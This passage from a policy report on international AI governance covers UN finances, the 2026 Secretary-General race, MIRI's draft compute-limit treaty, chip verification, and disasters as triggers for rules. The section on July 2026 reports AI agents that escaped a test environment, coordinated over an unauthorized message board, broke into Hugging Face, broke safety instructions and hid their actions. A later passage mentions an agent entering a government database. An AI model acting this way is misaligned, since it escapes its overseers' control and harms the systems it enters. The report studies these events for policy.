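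### What people tell pollsters

Reformers often point out that the public is more willing than governments to delegate power. In 2017 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization that promotes global governance, commissioned a survey in eight countries, including China, India and the United States. A BBC World Service poll covered 23 countries in 2005, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed Americans in 2006.

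| What people were asked about | Survey | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| A new supranational organization that makes enforceable decisions on global risks | Global Challenges Foundation | 71% |
| Stopping any one member from vetoing a decision that all other Security Council members support | BBC | 58% |
| Letting the UN enter countries to investigate human rights violations | Chicago Council | 75% |
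| Letting the UN fund itself with a small tax on things like arms or oil sales | Chicago Council | 45% |

The BBC poll found majorities for limiting the veto even in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only about a quarter of Russians agreed. In a later study of 17 countries, the political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli found that most people supported a world government if it was democratic and dealt only with global issues, with the United States as the main exception.

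These answers probably overstate support. The questions mention a benefit but usually no drawback, and Americans were much less supportive when the Chicago Council mentioned a tax. People may also imagine inspectors entering other countries rather than their own. The backlash against the World Health Organization shows how quickly opinion can turn once a power seems likely to affect people's own lives. Still, the polls suggest that voters would not automatically punish a government for agreeing to a limited authority.

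### Short of money

The United Nations would find it hard to take on such a role now. The Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 percent less than the year before, and the UN cut about 2,900 posts on 1 January (Navarro, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). The peacekeeping budget fell by 10 percent to $5.1 billion. In October Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget by another 1.2 percent for 2027 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026).

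The larger problem is that members do not pay what they have agreed to. They owed more than $6.5 billion in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). That is about three-quarters of a year's regular and peacekeeping budgets combined. Two years earlier, the same governments had promised in the Pact to pay "in full, on time and without conditions".

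An old accounting rule made this worse. Suppose members owe $100 but pay only $80, so the organization spends only $80. Under the rule, it had to credit the other $20 to members as unspent money, even though it had never received it, and even members that had not paid got a share. In June 2026 the Assembly suspended this practice for four years. The UN controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change would keep the UN afloat but would not fix its finances, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He expected the United States to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if it made no new payments.

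A large contributor can thus weaken the whole organization without casting a veto. A permanent member that lost its General Assembly vote over unpaid dues would still have its Security Council veto.

### Ten polls and no Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Assembly appoints his successor, but only on the Council's recommendation, which needs nine votes and no veto. The Council tests support in informal secret ballots. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for four of the eight candidates in the tenth poll, on 30 November:

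| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, UN trade chief, from Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, diplomat from the United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough votes but faced two likely vetoes. Nusseibeh had gained ground since the ninth poll, when three permanent members opposed her. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026) reports that after that poll the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, urged candidates without enough support to "step aside". By 4 December the Council had still not agreed. *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials were drafting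 plans for a vacancy and that some diplomats expected one of Guterres's deputies to act as caretaker.

The Council also took until December to settle on a Secretary-General in 1981 and 1996, so a late choice is not in itself a sign of collapse. Going around the Council has a less encouraging precedent. In 1950, after a Soviet veto, the Assembly extended Trygve Lie's term on its own. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation two years later.

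Grossi's candidacy shows a further difficulty. As head of the nuclear agency, he has to report on Iran without favouring any government, while his candidacy needs the approval of five governments that disagree about Iran. He may well keep the two roles apart, but a state under inspection has reason to doubt that he will.

### The United Nations or a separate agency

If states gave the United Nations power over dangerous technologies, they would have to give it to an existing organ or create a new one under the existing organs. The General Assembly mostly cannot bind states. The Security Council can, but not against a permanent member's wishes. The Secretary-General could run inspections, but would depend on the five permanent members for the job and on contributions that often arrive late. If governments had accepted the emergency platform in 2024, there might be no Secretary-General in office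 to start it on 1 January 2027.

A separate agency would avoid some of these problems. Its founders could choose their own voting rules, appoint a director without the Council's approval and begin before every great power had joined. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, for example, can inspect states and judge violations even when a permanent member objects. Such agencies can still lose funding, as the World Health Organization did when the United States left.

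A separate agency also could not bind a state that stayed out. If its members cut off trade with that state and this failed, they would need the Security Council to order wider sanctions, which one permanent member could still veto.

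## 2023–2026: advanced AI before the United Nations

The first prominent request from AI developers was also for a separate agency. In May 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than human experts in most fields. For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, this international authority could carry out inspections, require audits and restrict the release of systems. It would deal only with dangers to human survival and leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to each country.

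The next month, Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency. In July 2023 the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by the United Kingdom.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is an awkward template for an AI agency. Its inspectors account for nuclear material that is hard to make, whereas anyone with the file can copy a trained AI model. The closest equivalent to uranium is the specialized chips that developers need to train and run the largest models. The template is also politically awkward, because copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the five permanent members of the Security Council would exempt the United States and China, where the leading developers are.

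### The advisory body, the panel and the dialogue

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body of officials, company executives and academics. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN. The members considered proposing an international agency but decided against it for the time being. They wrote that states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but they did not specify how serious the risks would have to be.

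Governments accepted the two least demanding recommendations, the panel and the dialogue. They agreed on both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the September 2024 Pact for the Future, and the General Assembly created them in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it covers only non-military AI and writes annual reports and shorter briefs that can inform policy but may not prescribe it. The UN cannot review or veto the panel's findings.

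The United States opposed even this. In February 2026, it and Paraguay voted against the Assembly's appointment of the panel's members, while 117 states voted in favour.

The dialogue has limited authority. The resolution scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and provided for two co-chairs to summarize it, but governments were not to negotiate rules there. The co-chairs are then to look for "common understandings" among governments before a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

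The Security Council meanwhile kept discussing AI without acting on it. At its September 2025 debate, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, said that countries that distrust each other would need technology to verify any agreement, as they had needed it for nuclear weapons. He added that researchers were working on software and hardware for verification, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He also supported international "red lines", which more than 200 experts and former leaders had called for that week.

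### What a strict treaty would limit

The staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 they published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a detailed proposal for a strict AI treaty that includes draft articles. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

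The main limits are on training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
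| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only at registered, monitored sites |
| Research that makes AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify | Forbidden or restricted |

These limits are low. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed maximum. People could keep using many existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

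The number of chips matters because it determines how quickly someone could break the limit. An H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40 percent. Sixteen of them would therefore need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a data centre with 100,000 would need about seven hours. Small groups of chips can therefore stay in private hands, but a large data centre that inspectors do not know about could break the treaty's limit within a day.

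### Checking the hardware

Verification would start at the factory, where inspectors could count advanced AI chips as they leave and follow them to registered sites. Few factories make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, and all factories that make the most advanced ones depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Counting chips would be easier than accounting for uranium, which many countries can mine.

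Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. States would have to trace them through sales records and collect them at sites that inspectors could monitor. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites may detect. Staff could report violations, and member states could demand inspections of suspicious sites, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

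Inspectors would also need to know what the chips at registered sites are doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the model's training. Inspectors would pick some of the fingerprints, rerun only the matching pieces of training, and check whether they got the same result.

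If a company secretly devoted 1 percent of its chips' time to a forbidden project, and inspectors could recognize any sample from it, checking 300 random samples would give them a 95 percent chance of detecting the project. This would be a much better detection rate than plutonium accountants achieve in a large reprocessing plant, but the method works only if inspectors know about the chips and nobody can tamper with the fingerprints.

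### Who would punish a violator

The MIRI draft would create a technical body to run the inspections and judge whether states comply. It would leave punishment to the member states, which could restrict trade, sabotage a project, seize chips and, as a last resort, destroy a data centre by military force. They could also take these measures against states that had never joined. Members would not need a Security Council vote to act, so the proposal amounts to a separate agency backed by its members' armed forces.

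This might work against a small country that could not build its own chips, but it seems unlikely to work between the two leaders, China and the United States. If inspectors caught one of them cheating, the other would have to choose between resuming its own programme and attacking a nuclear power. Each government might still comply because it feared the other would resume, which is how most arms control between the superpowers worked. The treaty would then depend much more on whether each side could detect the other's cheating early than on its enforcement articles. The draft's legal basis for using force against non-members is also weak, since the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization.

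MIRI's staff admit that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, and warn that advances in AI could make one less effective.

### Technical objections

Training methods keep improving. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, in four years a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today, which is about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable AI each year. MIRI proposes lowering the limit when necessary and banning research on better methods.

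The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. An idea for a better training method can fit on a page, so inspectors would have to keep track of the people who could come up with one. Lilienthal's consultants had the same worry about atomic scientists in 1946.

Cheats could also divide a training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each, all below the registration limit, could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they worked as efficiently as one large cluster. At present they would be slower, because chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, but engineers are getting better at reducing the amount. The treaty would forbid this, but detecting it would depend on noticing that someone had acquired 1,600 chips.

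Limits on training do little about models that already exist. A company that has trained a capable model before the treaty begins can run thousands of copies, give them tools and let them work for longer. Inspectors would then have to look at how companies use their models, which would reveal much more about customers and military or commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem of inspections that expose too much. Chips that could prove how they were used without revealing anything else would help a great deal, but rivals would have to trust the hardware.

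A milder design avoids some of these difficulties. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each country's regulator enforced common standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits aviation regulators. Members would ban imports of AI products from countries that failed and exports of AI chips to them. Most governments would find exclusion from those markets expensive, but the United States and China would lose the least because they have large markets and industries of their own.

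### July 2026: the agents that left the test

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI's test environment. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), they coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, before people stopped them.

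The UN's scientific panel devoted its first brief, released on 21 September, to the incident. The panel found that three conditions researchers had long associated with loss of control had occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

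These two explanations call for different remedies. Better security at one company might have prevented the July incident, and a national regulator could require it. If the training methods are at fault, every developer that uses them has the same problem, and a company in one country can endanger people in another. The panel thought the evidence supported both explanations, because other research had also found agents with unintended goals. It warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

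The brief was useful and remarkably quick for the United Nations. It appeared within about two months of the incident, whereas WHO's investigators took a year to reach Wuhan. But the panel could only assess evidence. It has no right to enter a company or demand its records, and it cannot order companies to change how they train or test agents.

### The Security Council on 23 September

Two days after the panel published its brief, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting of ministers on the most advanced AI. New York University's Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. The subject was already prominent that week, with 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioning AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. On the day of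 the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Bengio, now co-chair of the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Licensing would be the most demanding of these measures because someone would need the power to refuse a licence.

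Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He called for common international standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings about weaknesses and threats. Judging by Xinhua's account, he asked for less than in 2023, when he wanted an authority that could inspect companies and restrict the release of their systems.

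Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify what the most advanced models can do. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for testing. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video.

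A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be easy to support because it would add little to existing law. Verifying compliance would add more but require access to models that companies and governments consider secret.

The people who made these requests had an interest in the outcome. International rules could protect established AI companies from newer competitors, and a company that asks for rules may expect to influence them. These interests are a reason to examine any particular rule carefully, but they do not make the warning false. Similarly, DuPont's interest in selling substitutes for CFCs did not make the ozone treaty a bad one.

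### How the governments answered

The United States rejected any new international authority over AI. Its representative, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered instead to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

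China took the opposite position and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In July 2025, it had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China gives up little by supporting an organization while the United States opposes one. Supporting one is also different from agreeing to foreign inspections of its data centres, and in 2021 China refused to let WHO audit laboratories in Wuhan.

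France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible, including expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, and that AI therefore falls within the Security Council's responsibility for international peace and security. France did not need the other members to accept this argument to hold a briefing, but a resolution under Chapter VII would depend on their accepting it.

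Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global standards.

The meeting created no new power. The United States could have vetoed a binding resolution, and Kratsios had ruled out the kind of authority the stronger requests would require.

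### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The American government was more willing to talk to China directly. The two countries had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026)). They held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Then, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to make the dialogue a regular forum and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

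Some commentators compared the channel to the hotline of 1963, but the AI channel's purpose is vaguer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) The AI channel is also harder to use than the hotline, because a government knows when it has launched a missile but may learn of an escaped AI agent only if a company reports it.

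*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, suggested an agenda for the next round of AI talks between China and the United States. The two sides would first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. A penalty for failing to report would make the reporting channel stricter than the convention on notification of nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl.

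It is doubtful whether that round took place on time. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that is not evidence of a separate working session.

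They did reach one agreement there. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than a 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described no way to check whether either military complies, and one would be hard to find, because a person who presses a button may simply be approving whatever the computer recommends.

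Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people must manage carefully. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) translates the adjective as "globalist", which would narrow his objection to international rules, but either version rules out an agency with power over American companies.

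Washington's two positions are consistent. In a bilateral channel, the United States decides what to disclose and can stop at any time, and no other country gets a vote. Chow cites former American officials who think the talks can also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can see this too, which gives it a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### Voluntary promises in Washington and Manchester

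On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting it into practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

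Auditors could get closer to the companies' systems than any UN body has. But the companies hire the auditors, and the accord is voluntary, so breaking it is not illegal. It also does not cover Chinese developers. The accord may help an international agreement mainly by providing tested methods and people who know how to use them, both of which inspectors would need. The American government could also use it to argue that no international body is necessary.

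On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that he wanted international principles before a dedicated British law on AI.

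The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China. However, it has no inspectors or permanent staff, its declarations are not treaties, and it works by consensus. Britain will probably have to choose between a text weak enough for Trump to sign and a stronger one without the United States. It will matter how the text defines "independent checks", which could mean anything from company-paid auditors to foreign inspectors.

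### The gap between requests and results

The table compares what people have asked for since 2023 with what governments have done, giving the highest step on the ladder of powers in each case.

| | Highest step | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | | |
| Altman and colleagues, 2023 | Inspecting and judging, with power to restrict releases | Any project above a threshold |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Using force | Members and non-members |
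| Bengio, 2026 | Judging, if a regulator can refuse a licence | Developers of the most advanced AI |
| Altman, 2026 | Setting standards | Developers of the most advanced AI |
| Amodei, 2026 | Inspecting, to verify what models can do | States and developers |
| **Results** | | |
| UN panel and dialogue | Collecting information | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel | Collecting information | Two governments, under rules not yet public |
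| Trump and Xi on military decisions | Setting standards | Two governments, with no known checks |
| White House accord | Inspecting, by auditors the companies hire | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Manchester Compact | Setting standards, possibly inspecting | Undecided |

The United Nations has reached only the first step, and it depends on what companies and governments choose to share. Altman asked for the second step in 2026, Amodei for the third and Bengio for the fourth. The accord reaches the third step, but no state has delegated anything through it. A national regulator could also issue a licence, so less of Bengio's request may need an international body than it appears from the table.

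Moving from common standards to inspection would be harder than moving from reports to standards, which would mostly take agreement among experts. Inspection would require the United States and China to admit outsiders to their most valuable companies. Most other governments have no such companies. They could create an agency without the United States and China, but it would have few leading developers to inspect.

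OpenAI's agents did not violate any treaty limit in July, because governments had not agreed on one. The United States, which had authority over the company, could have objected to an international investigation with more powers than the panel's, but it did not need to because governments had no agency to send.

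## Which disasters could move states to delegate

After OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, governments gave no international body any new power over AI. Some people in the field think that would take a much worse event. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, believes it is only a matter of time before AI causes a catastrophe like Chernobyl, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Gardels) reports that the head of one AI company told the computer scientist Stuart Russell that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on that scale. The executive regarded this as the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible disaster later.

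He was assuming that a disaster makes governments act. Political scientists have studied that assumption for four decades, though mostly within single countries.

### What turns a disaster into a rule

In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon described policy as three streams that mostly flow separately. The first contains the problems competing for attention, the second contains the proposals experts have worked out, and the third contains the politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens for a short time. A disaster can push a problem to the top of the agenda, but someone must already have a proposal, and enough politicians must want it.

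Chernobyl led to two conventions in five months partly because the drafters could start from guidelines on notification and emergency help that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. Resolution 1373 likewise drew on a finished treaty against financing terrorism.

Kingdon called disasters that draw attention to a problem "focusing events". Thomas Birkland later tightened this loose definition, as *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that harm is possible. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. COVID-19 fits this definition poorly because it spread gradually, affected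 everyone and did not surprise experts.

People also have to agree on the cause, because the accepted explanation narrows the choice of remedies. American school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law. Each side promotes its own account of the problem and tries to crowd out the other's. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that organized groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, but DeLeo and colleagues note that a single event usually does not create an opportunity to change policy, and that experience has to build up over several. They also warn against treating a new law as proof that a government has learned something, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

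International agreements are harder still. A legislature can outvote the opponents of a new rule, but governments can usually stay out of a treaty.

### Deaths, delay and power

The table counts months from when other governments learned of an event until states adopted the agreement that followed. The last column gives the highest step on the ladder of powers that an international body gained.

| Event | Deaths | Months to agreement | Highest step gained |
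|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 60 million or more | Agreed before it ended | Using force, subject to the veto |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 | No agreement | None |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very few | 8 | None |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | None at once | 28 | Setting standards |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 at first, perhaps thousands later | 5 | Collecting information |
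| Gas attack on Halabja, 1988 | Several thousand | 58 | Inspecting |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | None | About 70 | Inspecting, where states agree |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Less than 1 | Setting standards |
| SARS, 2003 | 774 | 27 | Collecting information |
| Fukushima, 2011 | One officially due to radiation | 47 | None |
| Sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | More than 80 | 15 | Judging violations |
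| COVID-19 | About 15 million by the end of 2021 | 53 | Setting standards |

Apart from the world war, the number of deaths in a disaster has little to do with how much power states grant afterward. States granted more power after the attack on Khan Shaykhun than after COVID-19, because the chemical weapons agency already existed and its members could outvote Russia.

Governments seem to take longer to agree to stronger measures. They needed less than six months to promise warnings after Chernobyl or to outlaw terrorist financing, but about five years to agree on chemical weapons inspectors. Inspection takes longer to negotiate because states want to settle what outsiders may see. Syria accepted inspectors five weeks after the Ghouta attack, but it was one weak state under threat of air strikes.

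Twelve cases are too few for a more exact conclusion. The dates also do not prove that an event caused the agreement that followed, since diplomats had been negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention for years before the Halabja attack.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, at least 30 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. Eckerman and Børsen (2018), in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities*, call the leak the largest chemical accident in history. More than 500,000 people breathed the gas, and between 3,000 and 10,000 died within weeks. Indian government figures cited in Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy among world’s major industrial accidents in a century* put the eventual death toll at 15,000.

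The Bhopal disaster was sudden, visible and far deadlier at first than Chernobyl, which followed less than seventeen months later. Yet no international body gained the right to inspect chemical plants for safety. The Ethical Trading Initiative, which campaigns for workers' rights, points to a 1993 International Labour Organization convention on preventing major industrial accidents. But the convention came more than eight years after the disaster, and only a small minority of states have ratified it. A proposed treaty on the duties of multinational companies was still at its third revised draft in October 2021 (Counterview, 2021). The United Nations also has principles on business and human rights, but UNDP's *The Road from Bhopal* describes the checks that companies make under them as voluntary.

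The gas from the Bhopal leak stayed in one city, in a poor country, so no powerful government had to protect its own people from it. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while its critics blamed neglected safety equipment. India concentrated on compensation and settled for $470 million in 1989. The United States, which had the most influence over the company, dealt with its own worry at home through a 1986 law that made companies tell American communities about the dangerous chemicals they held.

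### The error of counting only successes

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on governing AI, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the two world wars as evidence. Even if that were always true, most crises might still bring no such change. Suppose there have been 100 disasters and 10 strong treaties, 9 of which followed a disaster. Someone who studied only the treaties would see that 90 percent of them followed a disaster, but would miss that only 9 percent of disasters led to a treaty.

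Bhopal and the influenza of 1977 both belong in the second count. That year a strain that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared almost unchanged, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By a common estimate it killed 700,000 people, but it led to no international rules for laboratories. In a short paper for a research hackathon, James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem examined 21 biological warning shots and found that people usually recognized them but rarely made binding rules in response.

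The most systematic evidence comes from natural hazards. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compares floods, storms and similar events in 85 countries with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved their policies no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. This held whether the researchers measured severity by deaths, economic losses or people affected. Chile and Japan are both rich and had both suffered unusually many deaths, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none.

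The governments graded their own progress on a scale from 1 to 5, and the study covers only eight years of domestic policy, so it provides little direct evidence about treaties. But if a flood often fails to change policy in the country it hits, there is less reason to expect a distant disaster to change the policy of a great power.

A crisis is not strictly necessary either, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their Antarctic stations before anyone had fought over the continent.

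### Testing four future disasters

Past cases suggest five questions to ask about a future disaster. The first is whether its cause is clear, as it was for Chernobyl but not for COVID-19. The second is whether it hurts a great power, which Bhopal did not. The third is whether those responsible are enemies of all five permanent members, as the September 11 attackers were, which made it easy to act against them. The fourth is whether inspectors can check the facilities involved, which is much easier for a chemical plant than for a germ laboratory. The fifth is whether prevention would require any state to give up a lasting advantage, as giving up the atomic bomb would have and giving up CFCs did not.

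| | Terrorist nuclear explosion | Limited nuclear war | Engineered epidemic | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes, but perhaps not where the material came from | Yes | Probably not | Depends on company records |
| Harm to several great powers | One at most, but all would fear the next | Possibly, through famine | Yes | Possibly |
| Culprit is not a great power | Yes, unless its material was used | Only if none of them fought | Unknown | Probably not |
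| Remedy that inspectors can verify | Yes for civilian material | Yes for a defeated country | Partly | Partly |
| No lasting loss of advantage | Mostly | Not for the nuclear powers | Partly | No |

#### A terrorist nuclear explosion

A crude nuclear bomb in a large city could kill tens of thousands of people. The Security Council would probably respond within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks in 2001. It could order every state to meet fixed standards for guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium and to report any theft. It might also let international inspectors check security at civilian sites, which the existing treaty on protecting nuclear material does not provide for. But most material fit for weapons belongs to the armed forces of the nuclear powers, and those states would probably exempt it.

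Only a nuclear disaster would move states to delegate this much power. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin it had made itself, but the UN Security Council did not order states to outlaw the private making of such weapons until nine years later.

War is the main danger. The attacked country would try to find out which country the nuclear material came from. Scientists can compare the debris with known samples, but governments keep many of those samples secret, and a government that suspected the material came from its own stockpile would have good reason to say nothing. A country that had lost a city might not wait for laboratory results, since the United States attacked Afghanistan less than four weeks after September 11. Governments would also tighten their own ports and borders long before any inspectors arrived.

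#### A limited nuclear war

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan is the usual example of a war that could harm countries outside it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a large one could reduce harvests enough to starve more than two billion people. Other scientists expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. If the famine did happen, every great power would suffer, even though none of them had started the war.

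Iraq in 1991 is the best guide to what the Security Council might do after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. It could order the surviving governments to disarm, under inspection and sanctions, if they were too weak to refuse, but they might not be. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council unanimously called on them to stop their weapons programmes, and neither did.

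The five permanent members would be much less likely to accept such inspectors themselves, though they might agree to take missiles off high alert or cut their arsenals. Governments' reactions would depend on how the war ended as well as how many people died. If one side won quickly, other governments could conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, as several did after Hiroshima. Countries that already had them would hide and disperse them to protect them from a first strike, which would make inspection harder. And if a permanent member had fought in the war, it could veto any Security Council response.

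#### An engineered epidemic

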